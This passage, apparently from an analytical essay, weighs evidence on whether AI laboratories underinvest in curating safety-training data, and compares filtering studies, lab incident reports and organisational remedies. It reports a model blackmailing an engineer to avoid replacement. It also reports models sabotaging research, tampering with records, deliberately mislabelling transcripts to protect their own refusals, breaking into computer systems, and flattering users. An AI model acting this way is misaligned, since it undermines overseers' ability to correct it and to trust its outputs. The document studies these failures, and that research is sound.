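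| Safety test | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training | Qwen2.5 7B, new method | Llama 2 7B, ordinary training | Llama 2 7B, new method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 72.7% | 74.5% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| FFT (toxicity) | 21.7% | 26.8% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| DAN (jailbreaks) | 65.8% | 68.4% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

Every score improved, but most by less than three percentage points. The gains might be larger in practice, because the reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps and longer training would give a chatbot more chances to exploit a bad reward model. The comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained with the original labels, so it is unclear how much the flipped labels had reduced safety.

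Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on bad labels being different from the rest. If most raters made the same mistake, the method would probably keep their labels and might discard the few correct ones.

### Filtering safety pairs

Experiments on natural mistakes are more realistic than experiments on deliberately flipped labels, but harder to interpret. In the May 2026 study of curriculum learning, Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, discarding those unsuited to teaching refusal. They then trained three open models whose built-in refusals had already been removed. Before training, the models gave harmful responses to about 85% of the harmful requests in three benchmarks. After ordinary DPO on roughly 7,400 of the filtered pairs, this fell to 23.5%, with almost no needless refusals.

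This shows that a few thousand suitable pairs can teach a model a lot, but it doesn't show what the filtering contributed, because all the methods in the main comparison used filtered data. Training on an equally large random sample of the original pairs would have helped show that.

The study does test the order of training. For each prompt, the researchers compared the untrained model's response with the safe and unsafe ones, and counted the pair as easy if the model's response was closer to the safe one. They then trained the model on easy pairs before hard ones, in three stages, and updated the reference model after each. Harmful responses fell further, from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the success rate of five types of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by one to three points.

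So a developer could make a model much safer without changing any labels. That complicates the case for more curation, because curation should be compared with other uses of the money, including sorting existing pairs, which costs very little.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the amount of filtered data. These are the average rates of harmful responses with the new ordering:

| Share of the training pairs used | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
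|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12% | 46% |
| 75% | 10% | 16% |
| 100% | 11% | 4% |

The second half of the data improved Qwen greatly but didn't improve Llama. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that the best split between checking old pairs and buying new ones depends on the model, and that a strict filter can worsen results if it leaves too few pairs.

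How well the training data covers each category of harm may also matter. The models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the others. Malware and cyberattacks accounted for 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. A curator could have spotted this gap by comparing the category shares, without checking any labels. But scarcity doesn't explain everything, because the models gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse, the rarest category.

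### When removing bad pairs didn't improve the tradeoff

The clearest evidence against cleaning comes from Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*. They trained a copy of Alpaca 7B to be helpful and then to be safe, using 26,872 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used a safety classifier, MD-Judge, to score both responses in each pair, removed the 577 pairs in which the supposedly safer response was scored as much less safe than the other, and trained the model again.

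Removing 2.1% of the pairs made the model significantly safer under the same training settings. If the labels on those pairs had been random noise, the formula would predict a benefit equivalent to only about 9% more data. These labels probably did more damage than random noise would have because they consistently favoured harmful responses.

But a developer can also make a model safer by changing the training settings. DPO penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, and Tran and colleagues found that weakening this penalty during safety training made the model safer but less helpful. When they plotted safety against helpfulness, the models trained on cleaned data typically fell on the same curve as the others. Cleaning the data had made the model safer, but they could have achieved about the same safety and helpfulness with the original data and a weaker penalty.

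The researchers used MD-Judge both to choose which pairs to remove and as one of the two classifiers that measured safety. Some of the gain might therefore reflect MD-Judge's biases. If so, the true gain was smaller, and the case for cleaning is even weaker.

The study is also evidence that poor results don't always come from poor data. The models did worst on adult content, although the pairs on that topic were neither unusually scarce nor unusually bad. Some of the lost helpfulness came from the safety training itself, which made the model more likely to begin a refusal even when the prompt was random gibberish. Tran and colleagues measured this bias and subtracted it as the model wrote its answers, which made the model more helpful while keeping it safe, without further training.

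This result has limits. The researchers deleted suspicious pairs instead of correcting them, and they used a dataset with relatively few wrong labels. They also didn't rewrite any guidelines or add examples of harmless requests, either of which might have changed the tradeoff. A laboratory shouldn't expect much from only deleting the pairs its classifier flags, but it might do better if it works out why those pairs were wrong.

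### Quality without variety

Filtering for quality can also remove examples a model needs. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two public collections of fine-tuning examples, Tulu (about 0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). A large model rated the quality of each request and response.

They first tried a simple filter on a sample of 100,000 examples from each collection, keeping only those with excellent requests and highly rated responses. After training on the 80,000 or so examples that remained, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.3% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 48.1% after training on the full Tulu sample and 48.9% after training on the full SmolTalk sample. Its coding and instruction-following scores were lower than with either full sample.

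The filter had removed too many examples of certain kinds. Requests for information made up 12% of what remained, compared with 25% of Tulu and 20% of SmolTalk. The researchers relaxed the standard for underrepresented categories and added about 3,000 examples. The model's score rose from 66.6% to 69.5% on school maths problems and from 48.8% to 51.2% on a coding test.

Applying this recipe to the full collections produced a mixture of 808,000 examples, 14% smaller than Tulu and 27% smaller than SmolTalk. Llama averaged 51.6% after training on the mixture, compared with 50.3% for Tulu and 51.4% for SmolTalk. The lead over SmolTalk is small enough to be chance. The reduction in training data is more convincing, though the researchers had to run a 70-billion-parameter model over both collections to achieve it.

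These benchmarks mostly measure capability, and none tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the closest to a safety test. The new mixture scored 53.2% on it, better than Tulu's 46.4% but worse than SmolTalk's 55.7%. The lesson about variety probably still applies to safety data. A filter that kept only the clearest refusals could easily discard the awkward cases, such as a nurse asking about fatal doses, that teach a model when not to refuse.

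### A few very bad examples

A very small amount of bad data can make a model much less safe if nothing counteracts it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that fine-tuning on 13 deliberately unsafe examples sharply increased unsafe answers in three of four open models.

The 13 examples were the entire fine-tuning set, and someone had chosen them to make the models unsafe, so 13 mistakes in a set of 100,000 labels would not necessarily have the same effect. Accidental mistakes are usually milder, and correct examples outnumber them. The result is more relevant to small datasets that are used by themselves near the end of training. A developer could read every example in such a set in a few hours, so there is little excuse not to.

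### Where cleaning looks worth paying for

Cleaning looks most valuable when many bad labels share a cause, because buying more data can't fix them. It also looks valuable when random errors are common, when the right answer depends on a subtle distinction, or when a small dataset has a large influence on the model. Cleaning seems to help little when a dataset has only a few scattered errors and plenty of clear-cut examples. It may also help little if the real problem is the training method or a missing category.

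Cheap checks can be worthwhile even if the gain is small. At $3 each, having a person review the 577 pairs that Tran and colleagues removed would cost about $1,700, compared with about $81,000 for all 26,872. Collecting the right pairs from the start could save more. If each of the 92,840 pairs that Kumar and colleagues started with had cost $3 to label, each pair that passed their filter would have cost about $25. For that use, a developer could have paid several times as much per pair for a better collection process and still saved money.

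These are guesses based on assumed wages. Hardly any published experiments report what the cleaning cost, let alone the cost per unit of safety gained. Testing the quality-control claim directly would require spending equal sums on rechecking old labels and buying new ones, which these experiments don't do. Their models are also much smaller than those leading laboratories sell, and better models may need less cleaning or expose subtler mistakes.

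Running that test on small models takes little computing power. Kumar and colleagues' 45 main training runs, including the safety tests, took 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics card, or 10 to 13 hours each. A laboratory could run a similar comparison on its own labels in a few weeks, and most of the cost would be wages for labelling and checking.

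## Failures that laboratories traced to their safety data

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it as an assistant at a fictional company. The model was given emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card that the model did this in 84% of trials even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values.

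The test was deliberately extreme. The model had instructions to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and its only options were to blackmail someone or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers by email. Anthropic released the model and later traced the blackmail largely to a gap in its safety data.

### The missing tool-use examples

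Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety data might have covered the situations that led to it so poorly that Claude fell back on what it had learned from predicting text that included a lot of science fiction about hostile AI.

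The researchers concluded that the gap in the safety data was mostly to blame. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools such as an email account. This had been enough while people mainly used Claude to chat. Further safety training reduced the misbehaviour instead of increasing it, which is evidence against the other two explanations. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if its safety training applied less to other characters.

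The researchers then tried to fix the problem with better data. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a model judged that the assistant had resisted temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

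Choosing examples by their reward-model scores worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this was because the reward model, like Claude, was a poor guide to how an assistant should behave in these situations, and so had the same gap as the data it was used to check.

Changing how the assistant explained itself worked much better. The researchers generated the responses with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. The best of these datasets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

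| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and suggests faster ways to get approval. The dataset has no examples of Claude using tools, yet training on it worked as well as training on a test-like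 dataset 28 times its size, and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

Most of the benefit came from rewriting the answers once. Claude wrote the users' requests, revised them, and drafted the answers. It then compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials, hardly better than with no extra data. Skipping the revision of the requests made little difference.

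This is some of the best evidence from a leading laboratory that curation can matter more than volume. But it doesn't fully support the quality-control claim, because a model did the editing and Kutasov and colleagues didn't report the cost. The text was probably cheap to generate. If the model's output cost $15 per million tokens and Anthropic kept one token in ten, the 3 million tokens it kept would have cost $450, plus the cost of the input tokens. The researchers' time and their many unsuccessful datasets must have cost far more.

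Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution to models that had only learned to predict text. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AI. After a little chat training, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. (These figures are for a different starting model and for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above.)

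This method needs a lot of text. One mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and the researchers saw no sign that adding more had stopped helping. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

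One fix needed hardly any new material. The researchers took existing training tasks with harmful requests, added a list of tools the model didn't need, and made the background instructions more varied. The model's behaviour in the blackmail-style tests then improved slightly faster during training.

Money for data was probably not the main constraint. Anthropic didn't know that advice to a troubled user would work so well, and it took many experiments to find out. The gap in its safety data would have been easier to spot. Anthropic was already teaching Claude to use tools, so with some attention and little money, someone could have compared the skills Claude was learning with the situations in that data.

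### What the new data didn't fix

Anthropic has used these methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. But a model can do well on those tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on test-like scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

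Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces and found models that secretly sabotaged research they objected to, helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment, deliberately mislabelled transcripts, and helped an employee leak confidential information. In the payment scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 tampered with company records in one of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined those scenarios against particular models, so these rates aren't a fair ranking of the models or an estimate of what happens in real use. The researchers also didn't trace the failures to particular training data.

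The mislabelling is the most relevant finding here because it could corrupt safety data. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The models had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always that it hadn't.

When Claude Mythos Preview was told that transcripts with the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Its error rate fell to 27.8% when the prompt included no consequence, and to 16.7% when the wrong label would discourage refusals instead. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequences were reversed. In its reasoning, Mythos Preview sometimes identified the correct label before giving the wrong one.

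Models from other companies made fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Other models might mislabel transcripts about different values.

More labels from the same model wouldn't average out these mistakes, but a stricter guideline greatly reduced them. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7% when the guideline counted even an ethical refusal as not complying. With that guideline, the model gave no usable label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose. That is much better for a curator than a confident wrong answer, because a person can label the item instead.

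### The dataset that Anthropic left out

Another serious problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4 was that they would obey harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. With the right prompt, the model would try to buy fentanyl or stolen identities in simulated online markets. When prompted to help sell sham medical products through a health app, it nearly always complied.

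Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it had to change its safety training in several ways to fix the behaviour. The released model very rarely followed harmful system prompts, and on the medical app test its rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

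The mistake also affected outside testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed Apollo's results largely, but not entirely, to the model's excessive obedience to system prompts.

More spending on data production wouldn't have prevented this omission, because Anthropic already had the dataset. It needed a data steward to check that the dataset was in the training run, which could be as simple as comparing two lists. Relying on one dataset for an entire type of attack also made the omission more damaging. Anthropic hasn't explained how the dataset was left out, so it is unclear whether nobody was responsible for checking or somebody made a mistake.

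### Transcripts that got back in

Anthropic also had trouble keeping unwanted text out of its training data. Some early versions of Claude Opus 4 behaved as if they worked for "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from an Anthropic experiment on AI deception. Around 150,000 published transcripts from the experiment had ended up in the model's pretraining data without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional.

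Anthropic trained the model to respond normally to the experiment's prompts, which mostly fixed the problem. But the company could no longer trust tests based on that experiment. It said it would prevent a repeat by adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts so that its filters could recognise them.

Anthropic then trained on the transcripts again. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation. Other websites had copied the transcripts before Anthropic added the markers. A backup filter looked for similar text, but it compared text mostly against the experiment's software instead of the transcripts. The filters were also misconfigured, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that they weren't removing the transcripts. Teams had misunderstood each other about what the filters should do.

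Anthropic suspects that every Claude model it has released with knowledge from after December 2024 was trained on at least some of the transcripts. Keeping them out is a curation task, though they aren't safety training data as such. This case is stronger evidence of neglect than the missing tool-use examples, because Anthropic had already found the problem and announced a fix but apparently didn't keep checking that it worked.

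The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with bioweapons didn't run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months.

Anthropic was quicker to catch a mistake in a dataset for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The examples showed an assistant misbehaving and then admitting it. During training, a weight determines whether a model learns to write a passage or only reads it as context. A bug gave full weight to every passage by the assistant, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to admit it.

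At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started for it. Fixing the bug mostly solved this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the dataset was used. That must have wasted some computing power, so Anthropic will sometimes accept such a loss to get clean safety data once it sees the problem. Thezvi approves of the restart but thinks Anthropic shouldn't have described it as "an abundance of caution", because restarting should be normal.

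### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

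In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blames its model's sycophancy on a new source of preference data. The company had begun rewarding the model for responses that users gave a thumbs up and penalising it for those they gave a thumbs down. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

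Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main reward scores an honest answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.50. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.56. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI hasn't published the real scores or weights. Checking the ratings in this example for mistakes would find nothing wrong, because they accurately record what users liked, but they don't measure whether the advice was good.

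Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the updated model felt slightly off. But it scored well on the company's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI already knew that flattery was a risk. Its employees had discussed it for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But it had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release. After the failure, it began adding one and said it would block releases over problems of this kind even when its metrics were good.

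In this case, OpenAI lacked attention and judgement more than money. It was already paying experts to test the model but overruled them. It also admitted that it hadn't focused enough on how many people used ChatGPT for personal advice.

### Goblins in the training data

A mistake can also pass from one model to the next, as in a less serious case at OpenAI. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had started putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%.

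OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. A reward meant to make the personality playful had favoured responses that mentioned the creatures. The habit then spread to responses without that personality, and some of those responses became fine-tuning examples, which reinforced it.

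OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

Mentions of goblins are harmless, and OpenAI could reasonably have ignored them at first. But a worse habit, such as giving US hotline numbers to people in Kenya, could spread the same way. Such spread is a type of data cascade, and it becomes more likely as laboratories train models on other models' responses. The worse habit would also be harder to find, since a model can search for the word "goblin" more easily than for subtly bad advice.

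### Unforeseen or unfunded?

A gap in safety data directly supports the claim that laboratories knowingly spend too little only if someone at the laboratory had foreseen it and the company wouldn't pay to close it. None of these six cases clearly fits that description. The missing tool-use examples seem closest to a gap that nobody had foreseen. Flattery was a known risk that OpenAI hadn't made a priority, and the returning transcripts were a known problem that Anthropic thought it had fixed. The others look like ordinary mistakes.

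A gap that nobody foresaw can still result from underinvestment if the company should have paid someone to look for gaps. To judge whether it should have, we would need to know how often such searches find nothing, but the laboratories' accounts cover only problems that someone eventually found.

The six cases also come from only two companies, which chose which failures to explain. Anthropic accounts for four of them, which may mean that it is more open, not that it makes more mistakes. thezvi considered the disclosures in Anthropic's Risk Report moderately good news, because other mistakes at least as bad seemed likely anyway and Anthropic revealed surprisingly many.

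Some types of failure are also more embarrassing than others. A company can admit to a bug more comfortably than to having rejected a safety team's request for money. Suppose half of all failures are unfunded gaps, but laboratories are only a tenth as likely to publish those as the rest. Then about 9% of published cases would be unfunded gaps, and a set of six would include none of them 56% of the time. So their absence here is weak evidence that they are rare. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is real.)

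The companies' explanations could also be wrong. Outsiders can't inspect the data or repeat the training, and a missing dataset is a neater explanation than a dozen small causes. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is more convincing than most because they tested it by changing the data and measuring the effect. However, new data can fix a problem that had another cause, so the test doesn't prove that missing data caused the failure.

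In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. It examined training data going back to Claude 4 for the origin of the biased reasoning involved and found no definitive cause, although adding more safety training tasks reduced that reasoning.

Anthropic's response to the blackmail results is consistent with both sides of the argument about underinvestment. The company put a lot of work into the quality of its safety data only after an embarrassing failure, as one would expect if nobody gets credit for prevention. But Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic had checked for such problems during training. The company found the blackmail in a fictional test, before it knew of any real victims, and then funded the research to fix it. Spending heavily on tool-use examples before knowing what worked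 might also have been wasteful, since the 30 million tokens of filtered examples achieved so little.

If Anthropic has learned to invest in prevention, it should now find more gaps before they cause trouble. Its record since then is mixed. It caught the bug in the Fable 5 dataset during training, but its filters failed for several generations of models, and its pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of the break-ins.

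## Proposed remedies and how well they have worked

Someone responsible for checking Anthropic's filters might have noticed much sooner that they weren't removing the company's old test transcripts. Appointing people to look after data is a common remedy for neglect. The many others include reserving time for maintenance and passing laws. Companies have tried some remedies on factories and business records, and researchers have tried others on AI data. Hardly anyone has published a test of any of these remedies on a leading laboratory's private safety data.

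### A steward who can stop a release

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset have a maintenance plan, with a named maintainer and a funder. The plan would explain how to find and fix errors and outdated entries, and give other people a way to report mistakes or contest the data.

A data steward at a laboratory might look after all the labels about self-harm. When the policy authors change a rule, the steward would use a maintenance budget to have the old labels rechecked, so no team would have to give up money meant for new data. If the labels weren't ready, the steward could keep them out of the next training run or delay the release. That power would matter most just before a deadline, when the capability trap predicts that teams will skip checks.

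No published trial seems to have compared datasets with and without a steward. The idea is plausible and many organisations use it, but that is weak evidence that it works.

Repenning and Sterman describe a case that suggests relying on enforcement is risky. A company spent millions on a better product development process, with new software and closer monitoring. Its managers expected engineers to become more productive, so they started many new projects at the same time. The engineers had to learn the tools while doing their normal work, and many worked around the process to meet their deadlines. Another company with similar trouble hired "compliance managers" to enforce its new process. At a third, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects and hoped someone else's would come out first.

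A steward who can block a release but can't change the schedule could also give teams a strong reason to hide bad labels. The losses from blocking a release can far exceed the value of the labels, so the steward would need a rule about which problems are serious enough to justify it.

Some of the steward's checks could run automatically. At the workshop that Aroyo and colleagues describe, one speaker suggested testing datasets as programmers test code, by checking that labels have both the right format and the right meaning. A program can check the format, but checking the meaning is much harder to automate. A program can also check that every required dataset is in a training run, which would probably have caught the dataset that Anthropic left out of Claude Opus 4.

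### Measuring errors and removing their causes

Managers who see only the number of labels have little reason to reward accuracy, so one remedy is to measure error rates routinely. A laboratory could have an expert check 200 labels sampled from each dataset every month, much like Redman's Friday Afternoon Measurement. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 6% and 15%, which is precise enough to show that something needs fixing.

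In MIT Sloan Management Review, Redman recommends using such a baseline to find and remove the causes of errors. He claims that AT&T, Royal Dutch Shell, Chevron and Morningstar had great success with this approach. From their experience, he concludes that companies can eliminate the root causes of at least 80% of errors and cut the measurable costs by up to two thirds.

Redman sells this advice, and the article mentions only successes and gives no before-and-after figures for any of the four companies. Repenning and Sterman found that few improvement programmes of any kind produced significant results, though companies that seriously committed to quality management did outperform their competitors. This suggests that a determined company might achieve Redman's 80%, but a typical one should not expect to.

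A random sample can also miss a serious problem in a small part of the data. If 1% of a dataset concerns people in distress outside the United States, a sample of 200 labels will contain about two such cases. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found a weakness of this kind in XTREMESPEECH, a four-country collection with otherwise exemplary documentation. Its reliability score for Kenya was only 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A laboratory should therefore sample each important group separately, even though this means checking more labels.

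### Reserving time for maintenance

The best evidence for any organisational remedy comes from chemical plants. A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a model of Du Pont's maintenance problem and turned it into a role-playing game to get the company out of the capability trap. Players who skipped planned maintenance kept costs low until breakdowns mounted. Those who invested in it had higher costs and lower output at first, but both later improved. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

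Repenning and Sterman compare the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 with 23 similar plants that didn't:

| | Plants in the programme | Comparison plants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rise in time between pump failures, per doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. BP had planned to close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 for $215 million.

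One team at the Lima refinery stopped it from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000. The team could have done this eight years earlier, because some members already knew what was wrong and how to fix it. But they had believed they had no time for improvements and couldn't make a difference. Engineers who have put up with the same contradictory labels for years might find this familiar.

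These results are impressive, but the plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, so the ones that joined may have had better managers. At Lima, the threat of closure gave the workers who stayed another reason to try harder. Much of the Lima data comes from industry conference presentations, and Ledet later worked with other companies that wanted the game.

A laboratory could copy the central idea by reserving a fixed share of its labelling hours for maintenance. Suppose a team produces 1,000 labels a week and has to throw away 30% of them, leaving 700. If it spends a tenth of its time repairing the guideline, it will produce only 900 labels a week, of which 630 will be usable at first. After several weeks, once the repairs have cut the waste to 15%, 765 will be usable.

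A fixed share is a crude rule because it would be too much for a clean dataset and too little for a bad one. Repairs also may not last long if the laboratory keeps changing its policies. But managers can't quietly cut a fixed share a little each week. Even so, it may not survive a company-wide cut. Du Pont later reduced its workforce, which weakened the programme and limited its spread, although the company had conservatively estimated the programme's savings at more than $350 million a year.

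### Credit for dataset work

Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that papers about models led to jobs, while work on data earned little recognition. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people document datasets poorly because they don't value them, and then value them even less because nobody can see the work that went into them. When they wrote in 2021, leading conferences rarely accepted papers that were only about datasets.

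That year NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, so authors could now earn a prestigious publication for this work. The track first required a public link and a licence, and later added structured descriptions and a formal checklist, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025).

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from this track with papers in scientific data journals. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed how far their data could generalise, compared with 8% of the journal papers, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12%. The conference's expectations probably explain some of this gap, but NeurIPS authors also write for people who train models, while many authors in data journals don't.

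Other incentives haven't changed as much. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers and leaderboards still reward experiments on ever larger datasets. Publication also favours new datasets over repairs, so someone who corrects 3,000 labels in an old set of safety preferences may get only a thank-you rather than a paper.

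Companies could fix this underinvestment more easily than conferences can, because they decide whom to promote. A laboratory could credit a curator each time another team trains on their dataset, or count the errors the curator removed. But counting only errors would reward people for finding trivial ones. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that a laboratory has tried either approach, or that doing so improved the data.

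### Datasheets and other documentation

A datasheet is a standard form that describes a dataset. The best-known version has 57 questions about why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. The makers have to think about these questions to answer them, and other people can use the answers to judge whether the data suits their purpose. For safety data, the most useful entries would be the guideline, its version, and how the team settled disagreements.

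Many people who share datasets leave the documentation blank. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 "dataset cards", the documentation pages on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. *SIEVE* (2025) found that only 30.9% of the site's dataset repositories had any text in their cards, but these received 95% of the downloads.

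The datasets that people use have much better documentation than the average suggests. However, documentation often leaves out whole sections. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found that about two thirds described the data and its structure, but only 17% covered how the dataset was created and 9% covered considerations for using it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) looked at four sites where people share datasets and found that very few datasets had even half of the recommended information.

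Published research has similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Authors frequently reported how they recruited labellers and how much data was labelled. They often left out how they trained the labellers, what they paid them, how they settled disagreements and how often the labellers agreed. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2025 but remained uneven.

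Users also need to know which datasets went into a model. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's standard field. Someone who finds a serious mistake in a public safety dataset usually can't use this field to identify the models trained on it.

Requirements and automation can raise these numbers. According to *CroissantMiner* (2026), more than 700,000 datasets now have descriptions in Croissant, a machine-readable format. NeurIPS requires Croissant descriptions for dataset papers. But gaps in coverage remain, and a fully described dataset can still be poor. Winata and colleagues complain that datasheets describe datasets without measuring their quality, and that busy reviewers treat checklists as a formality. They propose scoring datasets against detailed rubrics,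 with help from models.

A datasheet could truthfully record that all five raters followed the guideline and preferred the US hotline. Documentation would help a later user spot the problem, but someone would still have to read it and pay to fix the data.

### Contracts, pay and steadier work

Vendors will put more effort into accuracy if they lose money when their labels are bad, so a contract could include an acceptance test. Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 labels for $30,000, has its own expert check 100 of them, and rejects the batch if more than five are wrong. A batch with 2% of its labels wrong would pass about 98% of the time, and one with 10% wrong would pass about 6% of the time. If each check took six minutes at $85 an hour, the test would cost $850, less than 3% of the price of the labels.

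Laboratories and vendors don't seem to publish the quality terms in their contracts, so it is unclear how many already work this way. The test also depends on the expert being right. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found noise above 20% in preference data. If an honest rater and an expert disagree on 20% of items because the choices are close, even a careful vendor would almost always fail this test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that nobody knows exactly how label quality affects the finished model, which makes it hard to set a fair penalty.

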